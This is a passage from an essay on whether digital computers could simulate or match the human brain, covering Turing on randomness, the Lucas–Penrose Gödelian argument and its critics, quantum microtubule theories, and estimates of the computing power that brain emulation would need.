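Arthur Eddington's objection, which Turing mentioned in his 1951 lecture, goes beyond the problem that nobody can measure a system's state accurately enough. According to quantum mechanics, a particle doesn't have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, so there is no exact starting state to measure. If events in the brain depend on quantum chance, calculation can't predict the brain's behaviour even in theory.

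Later in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on "something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium". He didn't present this as a reply to Eddington, but it works as one. No calculation can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, but physicists know the odds, about 1 in 2,300 in any given year. A computer can calculate such probabilities and then pick an outcome at random, using a real piece of radium if necessary. The simulated decays will happen at different times from those in the original system, but so would the decays in a second sample of radium.

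Turing thought even the radium was unnecessary, because it's easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. In 1950 he had suggested using the digits of π in place of a random element. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Programmers now call such methods *pseudorandom*. They use a fixed rule to expand a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random.

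A pseudorandom stream is not truly random, and no program could produce one that is. Copeland and Shagrir cite Church's 1940 proof that every infinite, truly random sequence is uncomputable. Suppose a program could print such a sequence. A gambler could run it ahead of time, bet only on the places where the next digit will be 1, and win every bet. But no rule that a computer can follow should beat the odds on a random sequence, so no such program can exist.

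The bold version of the physical thesis fails in a universe with genuine randomness and no limit on how many random digits a system can produce, because a Turing machine can't reproduce an endless random sequence to "any specified degree of accuracy". Copeland and Shagrir say nobody knows whether such a system exists or could exist. They disagree about the modest version. Copeland thinks an ordinary computer with a random element attached would refute it, again assuming unlimited output, but Shagrir denies that such a computer *computes* the digits it produces.

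The brain-only claim holds either way, because a brain undergoes only finitely many chance events in a lifetime, and any finite list is computable. The simulation also doesn't have to reproduce the events that actually happened, because if a person's chance events had gone differently, they would have had somewhat different thoughts but been just as intelligent.

A simulated brain should work as well with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones. If it worked worse, its behaviour could be used to tell the two apart. For a good modern generator, no known test does this much better than trying every seed, and a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. It would be very surprising if ordinary thinking included a much better test. If it did, engineers could supply the simulation with random numbers from a physical noise source, which many processors already contain.

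In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, Jeffrey Heninger, one of the AI Impacts page's two main authors, doubts that a complicated deterministic system plus "a simple random number generator" can model a complicated indeterministic one, such as a human being. He is right if this means calculating a single fixed course of thought and then adding a little randomness to the result. But a simulation can make a separate random choice at every synapse and every time step, with odds that depend on what the neighbouring cells have just done. Heninger would need to show that the odds are uncomputable, or that no set of local choices could reproduce them. He suspects that quantum effects in the brain would make the difference, but that claim about brain physics needs its own evidence. Whether anyone could learn the right odds is a separate question, as is Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's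 argument that systems like the brain can't be modelled.

### What would rescue the objection

A commenter under the LessWrong post sketched the argument that the post left out. For it to work, rounding off neurons' activity would have to destroy certain chaotic cascades, and intelligence would have to depend on those cascades. Both claims need evidence, and the first is hard to reconcile with the fact that computers run chaotic equations every day.

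Evidence for the objection would have to show that losing precision makes people think worse, not just differently. For example, experimenters might disturb neurons by amounts well below the neurons' natural noise and find that people consistently reasoned worse. That would suggest that thought depends on digits that a rounded simulation might lose. Even then, a computer could keep more digits, so the objection would succeed only if no finite number were enough. Nobody has reported such a result, and it is hard to see how a brain could use digits that its own noise erases within a fraction of a second.

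Chance can help with thinking. Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random until one works, which saves keeping track of the numbers already tried. Random picks will find the answer, 81, whether they come from dice, the decay of radium or the digits of π.

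## Whether the brain does something no computer can

The brain-only claim would be false if people could do something that no program can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argue that people can. They think a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows that no program could match what human mathematicians can know.

### Gödel's theorem

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check whether a proof follows them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that for any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements in the system's own language that it can neither prove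 nor disprove. His second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct an arithmetical statement, G(F), that amounts to "F has no proof of G(F)". If F had a proof of G(F), checking it would be a routine calculation that F can carry out, so F would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. That is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G(F), which means G(F) is true.

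Penrose prefers a version about programs, whose proof closely resembles Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another will stop. Suppose a program A is designed to identify programs that run forever. It may give no answer, but it never gives a wrong one. Then at least one program runs forever that A cannot identify, and anyone who knows that A is never wrong can work out which program it is.

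### From the theorem to the brain

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He wrote the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article, as Lucas recalled in a retrospect (2003). Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it runs:

1. Suppose some program produces exactly the arithmetical truths that human mathematicians can establish.
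2. A program has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system, F.
3. Human mathematicians are consistent, so F is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove G(F).
5. Mathematicians know that they are consistent, so they can see that F is consistent and that G(F) is true.
6. Mathematicians can therefore establish a truth that the program can't produce, which contradicts step 1.

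A programmer could respond by adding G(F) to the program, but Lucas points out that the enlarged program corresponds to a new formal system with its own Gödel statement. The same is true of a program that keeps adding Gödel statements automatically. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one specific machine and Lucas then finds a truth it can't produce.

Lucas concluded that no mechanical model of the mind can be complete. Penrose concluded that brains use uncomputable physics. If he is right, both the bold version of the physical thesis and the brain-only claim are false.

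The trouble is in steps 3 and 5. From Gödel's reasoning, the mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that F can prove this too. To go further than F and conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In a 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes. In 1950 he called the argument the "mathematical objection" and replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He also noted that people often give wrong answers, and that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them.

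Lucas had a good answer to the last point. He was asking whether any single machine could be equivalent to a mind, so beating each candidate in turn would be enough. Turing's point about mistakes is harder to answer. Suppose a mathematician asserts 10,000 statements and is right 999 times out of 1,000. About ten will be false. If even one contradicts another of her assertions, a formal system with all her assertions as theorems is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel statement, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what it can prove.

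Lucas replies that people are fallible without being inconsistent in this sense. They don't assert everything, and they withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. He compares their mistakes to a machine's occasional malfunctions, and says a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, disagrees, arguing that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that can retract earlier conclusions. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) gives Lucas's position some support by extending incompleteness to systems whose theorems a program settles on only in the long run. But to use the extended theorem against such a program, a mathematician would still have to know that the statements it finally settles on are consistent.

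Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, where the hardware does something its design doesn't allow, from errors of conclusion, where a machine works as designed but prints something false. Lucas overlooks the second kind when he compares mistakes to malfunctions. A computer simulating a mathematician's neurons could calculate every voltage correctly while the simulated mathematician made a mistake in algebra.

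Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, accepts that mathematicians make errors but says these are correctable. He is concerned with what mathematicians could recognise in principle, and warns that if human mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse with it. But the brain-only claim is about actual brains. As Putnam says, finding the program that an actual mathematician's brain runs would be different from finding the one an ideal mathematician's brain would run. If no program captures ideal mathematics, that is a fact about a standard people aim at, and physicists don't need new forces to explain it.

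Penrose asks how people could even approach an uncomputable ideal if they were computational themselves. A computer can approach one by running every program in turn, a few steps at a time, and listing those that stop. The list gets closer and closer to complete, although no computer can decide for every program whether it will stop.

### Whether mathematicians could know their own program is consistent

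Even if we let Penrose talk about ideal mathematicians and assume they never make a lasting mistake, step 5 doesn't follow. People could be consistent, and even know that they are, without being able to look at F and see that F is consistent.

Putnam imagines the program as code that fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. It might generate exactly the rules that mathematicians consciously rely on, and each rule might be obviously sound, without anyone understanding the code well enough to tell that it generates them. Putnam thinks Penrose considered programs simple enough to grasp and programs too long to write down, but overlooked programs that people could write down without understanding them.

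Penrose had argued that F must consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that a simulated brain looks like a program that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", not like a set of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain. People also can't discover by introspection which program they are. They might learn it from a brain scan, but they would then be using information from outside F, and it's no contradiction if F plus a brain scan can prove more than F alone.

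In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle, or both. He believed the first but didn't think he had proved it. He said that a finite rule might produce everything humans can prove, but that humans could then never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct.

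Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, formalizes this discussion. He is generous to Lucas and Penrose in assuming an ideal mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Gödel's either-or claim is provable in this framework, but results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that no argument in it can establish that the mind surpasses every machine. A defender of Lucas would therefore have to add another assumption about human knowledge and justify it.

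Penrose also asks where such an incomprehensible program could have come from. Human ancestors didn't need advanced set theory, so natural selection would not have favoured a program for doing it. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be uncomputable. But selection could equally have favoured a computable general capacity to learn and reason, which would explain human mathematical ability just as well.

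He adds that if engineers produced the program by machine learning, they would know the learning procedure and could work out the corresponding formal system from it. This may be true, but step 5 requires them to know that everything the program asserts is true. AI developers today know exactly how they trained their systems, and they still can't conclude this about them.

### Penrose's second argument

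*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which avoids these problems because the mathematician doesn't have to recognise or understand F. Here, "I am F" means "F captures every method of proof available to humans".

1. Suppose I am F.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, the system that results from adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
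4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to derive whatever I can derive from that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers found this argument much more challenging than the first, but he eventually traced the contradiction to the assumption that we know we are sound. Suppose a reasoner is certain of its own consistency and considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". It can work out that believing the sentence would make it inconsistent, so it concludes that it doesn't believe the sentence. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so the reasoner now believes it. Chalmers's formal version of this reasoning never assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument may come from the claim to know one's own soundness rather than from the supposition that F is a program.

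Penrose answers that the contradiction arises only if a reasoner may hold beliefs about anything. He restricts the beliefs to statements that some particular program never stops. An imaginary being that asserted such statements exactly when they were true could trust itself without contradiction, because Chalmers's sentence isn't a statement of this kind.

This is a fair answer to Chalmers, but it doesn't establish that Penrose's own reasoning is valid. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system with a notion of truth flexible enough to express the argument, and found that the argument is invalid there. That system can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's either-or claim. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can straightforwardly formalise the argument, although Penrose's broader strategy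 works in one specially designed theory. So the argument isn't a proof as it stands, and a repaired version would be only as convincing as the theory of truth it relies on.

### Savelyev's prisoner

In *Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (2018), the mathematician Yasha Savelyev tries to reach the same conclusion without Gödel's theorem. In his thought experiment, a prisoner has a powerful computer. The jailer gives him a program that supposedly predicts his response, then asks him for a whole number. The prisoner goes free if he can show the prediction is wrong.

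The prisoner's obvious plan is to run the program and add 1 to its answer, but the program may never finish, because it has to predict a prisoner who is himself running it. Simple software following the same plan would get stuck in the same way, so the plan alone doesn't distinguish people from computers. Savelyev avoids this problem by letting the prisoner reason about his own decisions and exploit the difference in speed between himself and his computer.

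Savelyev then proves that if the prisoner is "sane" and his thinking is entirely computable, the prisoner can't be "sound". A sane prisoner, among other things, asserts his own soundness, and a sound prisoner always makes a correct choice about which computation is equivalent to the prediction. Savelyev concludes that either some human thinking is uncomputable or human reasoning is fundamentally unsound. He rejects the second possibility, partly because people trust mathematics with their lives.

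His proof therefore assumes that people are sound and can rightly say so. This assumption is narrower than Lucas's because it concerns one type of decision, but a defender of computable minds can deny it for the same reasons. Savelyev also says that his paper doesn't rule out a program that fools any given examiner in Turing's imitation game for a limited time. His argument is therefore compatible with human-level machine intelligence, which doesn't require a machine to be mathematically equivalent to a person.

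*Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024), a later paper in the same line, concludes only that an idealised mathematician can't disprove the existence of uncomputable physical processes. This much weaker conclusion is compatible with the brain-only claim.

### Mathematics by machine

Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some famously hard problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

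Results like this remove what looked like a gap between human and machine mathematics. In 1995 Feferman, who thought Penrose's argument proved nothing, still regarded understanding as the part of mathematical thought that "machines cannot share with us". Penrose wrote in 1996 that he certainly didn't believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the robot in his book that discusses Gödel's theorem with its designer. Ordinary digital computers now do research mathematics and converse fluently. Penrose could say that AI systems' understanding comes from the human writing they learn from. This may explain a good deal, but a construction no human had thought of can't simply be a stored answer.

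But the machine proofs don't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem. Lucas allowed in 1961 that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and claimed only that each machine has one weakness. Lean's rules form a formal system, so if they are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. Since the argument concerns everything an ideal mathematician could establish, no finite list of machine proofs can settle it.

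A finite list of human proofs can't settle the question either. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person's total output is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose replied that one could dismiss any physical theory this way; astronomers' observations of the planets, for example, are also finite, and a big enough table could list them. He also pointed out that somebody would need understanding to fill a table with correct mathematical answers. His first reply is reasonable, since scientists look for the best explanation of a finite record rather than just listing it. But by that standard the computer proofs of 2026 count against him, because he proposed uncomputable brain processes to explain how people can do deep mathematics, and computable processes now do it too.

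### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose also needs a process in the brain that could be uncomputable. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of several states, but a measurement finds only one of them. Penrose looks to a future theory to explain this collapse to a single state. He thinks that gravity causes it and that the choice of outcome is uncomputable. A random choice wouldn't be enough, because a computer can imitate quantum chance with random numbers.

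With Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, he proposed that the process takes place in *microtubules*, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help to give cells their structure. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, the proteins in a microtubule enter a superposition of different shapes. It collapses by itself after a time of about

*t* = ħ / *E*

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. The more mass is involved, the sooner the collapse. Hameroff and Penrose suggested collapses about 40 times a second, so the superposition would have to last for about 25 milliseconds.

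Contact with surrounding molecules normally destroys superpositions much faster than this, a process called *decoherence*. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The second figure is more than 100 billion times too short.

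Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a different model, and that his formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists usually observe. In their model, the superposed states lie much closer together, and the proteins disturb their surroundings less than the moving charges he assumed. With these and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Even the longer time is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. They suggested that ordered water, charged particles and a protein gel around the microtubules might protect the superposition and make it last another thousand times longer. Nobody has shown that this happens in a living neuron.

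Two experiments published in 2024 have encouraged supporters of the theory. Babcock and colleagues, in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, found that microtubules re-emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than their separate proteins do. This suggests that many molecules are emitting light together, a quantum effect, at room temperature. But the theory requires long-lasting superpositions of protein shapes, whereas this effect involves light and ends within billionths of a second.

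In the other experiment, Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* reports that the treated rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness. Michael Wiest, who led the work, argued in a 2025 review that such findings support a quantum theory of consciousness. The findings suggest that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but a drug that changes the structure of a neuron could cause this delay through ordinary chemistry.

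Neither experiment tested whether gravity causes collapse, but an earlier one tested the simplest version of that idea, which predicts that collapsing particles give off faint radiation. Donadi and colleagues (2021), in *Underground Test of Gravity-Related Wave Function Collapse*, looked for this radiation beneath a mountain in Italy and found too little for that version to be true. Versions that predict no such radiation remain possible.

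Even if physicists found long-lived superpositions in microtubules, this would be evidence of quantum processes in the brain, not of uncomputable ones. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system, given enough time and memory, and Babcock and colleagues used computer models to study the light emission they measured. Penrose acknowledges that no direct experiment could show that the physical world is uncomputable. He thinks physicists would have to find a theory with uncomputable laws, test its other predictions, and infer from their success that the world is uncomputable, much as they once inferred from the success of Newton's theory that planets move deterministically. He concedes that nobody has found such a theory yet.

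## How much computing a brain simulation would take

A brain simulation could be possible in principle and still need more memory than all the matter in the visible universe could hold. Premise 3 would then be true but of no use to anyone trying to build one. Published estimates of the computing required range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ arithmetic operations a second, mainly because researchers disagree about how much detail to include.

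### Efficient simulation

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For a problem of size 100, *n*² steps is 10,000, but 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The *extended Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that an ordinary computer, modelled as a Turing machine that can make random choices, can efficiently simulate any reasonable model of computation. Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani, whose wording Copeland and Shagrir use, take "reasonable" to mean physically realisable in principle. This claim is much stronger than the 1936 thesis, which puts no limit on computing time. If something similar held for all physical systems, simulating a brain would take only moderately more computing than simulating a small piece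 of one.

Quantum computers appear to be a counterexample to the extended thesis. Peter Shor found an efficient way that a quantum computer could split a large number into its prime factors, and the best known method for ordinary computers is far slower. Copeland and Shagrir call this counterexample controversial, because some computer scientists doubt that the machine Shor's method needs is physically reasonable. But even if Shor's method refutes the extended thesis, it wouldn't affect premise 3, because an ordinary computer can still do everything the quantum computer does, only much more slowly.

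### Fifty particles and three hundred

The slowness comes from how many numbers it takes to describe a quantum state. A row of *n* coins takes *n* binary digits to describe, one for each coin. But *n* quantum particles with two basic states each can be in a superposition of all 2ⁿ combinations of those states, and the description needs a separate number for each combination.

Each of these numbers takes 16 bytes at standard precision. By this rule, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Europe’s Supercomputer Simulates 50 Qubits Universally*, 32 particles need 64 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer has, and 40 need 256 times as much. Fifty particles need

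2⁵⁰ × 16 bytes ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bytes,

or 18 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Three hundred particles need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to store them in.

Researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany have worked against this limit for years. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *World Record* (2017) reports that they simulated 42 particles in 2010, 43 in 2012 and then 45, which took more than half a petabyte. In 2025 they reached 50 on the supercomputer JUPITER, so better computers and software had added eight particles in fifteen years. They needed only about 2 petabytes for the 50, quantum.security reports, because they compressed the numbers roughly eightfold. Each extra particle doubles the list of numbers, so that compression made room for only three more particles.

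A program can avoid storing the whole list by working through the particles' possible histories one at a time and adding up their contributions. This saves memory but takes even more time, because the number of histories also grows exponentially. Physicists can often simulate weakly linked particles much more efficiently, but no known shortcut works for every quantum system.

A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so simulating it exactly at the quantum level is hopeless on ordinary computers. In practice, the existence-proof argument works only if a coarser description of the brain is good enough.

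### When small details can be left out

A simulation can omit small-scale detail if the large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this *scale separation*. An engineer can predict what a laptop will do from its 0s and 1s without following the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a prediction has to include both.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one level below which the details stop mattering, and say that brain emulation would be infeasible otherwise. One candidate is the level at which a simulation can track chemical concentrations instead of individual molecules. Another is the synapse, where a simple rule for how strongly one neuron affects the next might replace the chemistry.

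The brain's noise and the rapid loss of quantum superpositions in warm tissue are both good reasons to expect such a level well above single atoms. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, that what happens inside a neuron can affect how someone performs a task only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals can therefore skip everything else inside the cell.

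This argument doesn't show how hard the signals are to reproduce. If a neuron's firing depended on thousands of local chemical reactions, a model would have to include them or use a simpler rule that gives the same results. Carlsmith found that experts differ on where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out.

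### Turing's figures for storage

Turing's own figures were mostly about memory. In 1950 he cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, and inclined towards the low end. He thought the higher types of thinking used only a small fraction of this. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play his imitation game satisfactorily, at least against a blind man. That many digits take up 125 megabytes, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

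A year later, in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. His earlier count of that computer's possible states implies that it stored about 166,000 digits. A hundred times that is about 17 million digits, about a sixtieth of his figure for the imitation game, though he gave the hundredfold increase as a minimum.

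Turing did not show how he derived any of these numbers. He was also too optimistic about speed. He pointed out that the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but a brain has around 10¹¹ nerve cells working at the same time, and the computers of 1950 did roughly one thing at a time.

### From networks to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. At each level they multiplied the number of things to track by the number of updates per second and the number of arithmetic operations per update. Some of their levels are:

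| What the simulation tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | Operations per update | Operations per second | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10² | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| Individual spikes | 10¹⁵ connections | 10³ | 10 | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10²² | 10 |
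| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires. The 10¹⁵ connections come from 10¹¹ neurons with about 10⁴ synapses each. A compartment is a short stretch of a neuron, small enough to treat as having a single voltage.

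The total of 10¹⁸ for spikes looks like an arithmetic mistake, since 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10 is 10¹⁹, as Carlsmith notes. All the figures are so rough that a factor of ten makes little difference, except when comparing them with a particular computer.

Simulating concentrations instead of single molecules reduces the computing needed by a factor of 10¹⁸. A factor of 10⁷ comes from having fewer things to track, and the other 10¹¹ comes from updating them less often, since molecules jostle on a timescale of 10⁻¹⁵ seconds and concentrations change far more slowly.

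An early simulation gives some support to the figure for voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a model of 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. A supercomputer with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ operations a second took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second, so a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses would need about 6 × 10²¹. This is close enough to 10²² to show that the estimate is realistic for this kind of model, though it doesn't show that such a model would think.

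Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation. Most participants thought the right level of detail lay between spikes and concentrations of small molecules, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s to simulate. Carlsmith warns that people who attend such a workshop are unlikely to be a representative sample.

### Matching what the brain does

Carlsmith asked a different question, which is closer to what the existence-proof argument needs. He wanted to know how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, whether or not the computer copied its workings. His main estimate starts from the spikes that arrive at synapses:

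- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each one receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.
- Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes therefore arrive at synapses every second.
- In the simplest model, each arrival takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage.

This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. He raises the upper end to 10¹⁷ to cover learning and more complicated signalling. Allowing a hundred operations per spike, for instance, would raise it that far.

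The firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Bostrom in 1998 and Kurzweil in 1999 used 100 and 200 signals a second, and got about 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. But Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith also points out that most estimates of this type multiply synapses by firing rates in the same way. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

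Carlsmith's simple model and the spike row of the table both represent spiking neurons, but their computing requirements differ by a factor of at least 10⁴. Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection a thousand times a second, with ten operations per update. Carlsmith counts one operation each time a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second. His lower figure holds only if the hardware can skip synapses when no spike arrives, and many AI chips still carry out multiplications by zero.

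Carlsmith checks the result by other methods, including a physical limit. Erasing one binary digit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ digits a second. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but it is part of why he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ operations a second. If he is right, most of the 10⁴³ operations in the estimate for single molecules go to calculating how molecules move, and very few are needed for thinking.

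Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but not how to build a bridge with them, and a better design might use fewer.

### What the computers of 2026 could run

The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, does 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the list's main test (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). On a second test, which depends more on moving data around the machine, it does only 2.2 × 10¹⁶, a hundred times less (TOP500, 2026, *HPCG*). Its speed on a brain simulation would probably fall between the two, because each neuron sends signals to thousands of others that may be stored on distant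 processors.

Clusters built for AI are larger. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and AI companies run clusters of hundreds of thousands of similar or better chips. Their nominal capacity is therefore around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. The low precision is not a serious problem here, since Carlsmith guesses that eight bits would be enough for the simple synapse model. With 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, a cluster of 500,000 chips has 50 petabytes.

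On these figures, Carlsmith's whole range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ and the first two rows of the table are within reach. LineShine would run the spiking model about 5 times slower than real time if it performed at its best test score, and about 450 times slower at the worse one. A large AI cluster could in principle run the model in real time.

The voltage model fits in a large cluster's memory but would run much slower than real time. LineShine would need 76 minutes for each simulated second at its best speed and about five days at its lower speed. That is too slow for conversation but would still satisfy the argument's conclusion, which sets no time limit. Simulating chemical concentrations is beyond present machines, because it needs about twenty times the memory of even the 500,000-chip cluster. Simulating single molecules for one second would take LineShine about ten million times the age of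 the universe, and no foreseeable improvement in hardware would close that gap.

In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, which didn't have enough memory to store the connections. His program regenerated them whenever it needed them, and one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. This method works for random connections generated by a formula, but it wouldn't work for a particular person's brain, because the simulation would need that person's actual connections.

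Of Sandberg and Bostrom's two main forecasts, the optimistic one was that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2019, and the cautious one was that it would do so in 2042. A graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second now costs $2,000, so a million dollars buys about 5 × 10¹⁶. That is well ahead of the cautious trend and far behind the optimistic one.

These estimates vary with the level of detail simulated. Carlsmith records the neuroscientist Henry Markram's figures of 10¹⁸ operations a second for a very detailed brain simulation and about 4 × 10²⁹ for a molecular one. People often mistakenly quote a single estimate as *the* computing power of the brain, and their choice of figure can make human-level AI sound either close or absurd. Neither figure means much without an explanation of what the simulation tracks and why intelligence needs that level of detail.

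### Hassabis's conjecture

All these estimates assume that a computer has to work through the brain's activity step by step. Demis Hassabis suspects there is often a shorter way. In the interview with James Manyika, he conjectures that classical (non-quantum) computers may be able to simulate or learn most natural systems. He reasons that cells, mountains and the orbits of planets have stable structures that evolved or survived over time, so they should contain patterns that a neural network may be able to learn.

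Hassabis's main example is protein folding. AlphaFold finds a protein's shape without searching through its 10³⁰⁰ possibilities. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaGo picks good moves in the board game Go, which has 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Hassabis credits "precompute", the large amount of calculation done in training, which lets the finished network evaluate only plausible answers. Training can take far more computation than using the network afterward. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

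AlphaFold shows that a computer can answer a hard question about a natural system without simulating the system in detail. This is encouraging for the brain-only claim, which requires only the right behaviour. But AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, not the motions that produce it, and a brain produces behaviour throughout a lifetime. Hassabis says modelling even a single cell will require doing much better than AlphaFold 3, which models interactions between pairs of molecules.

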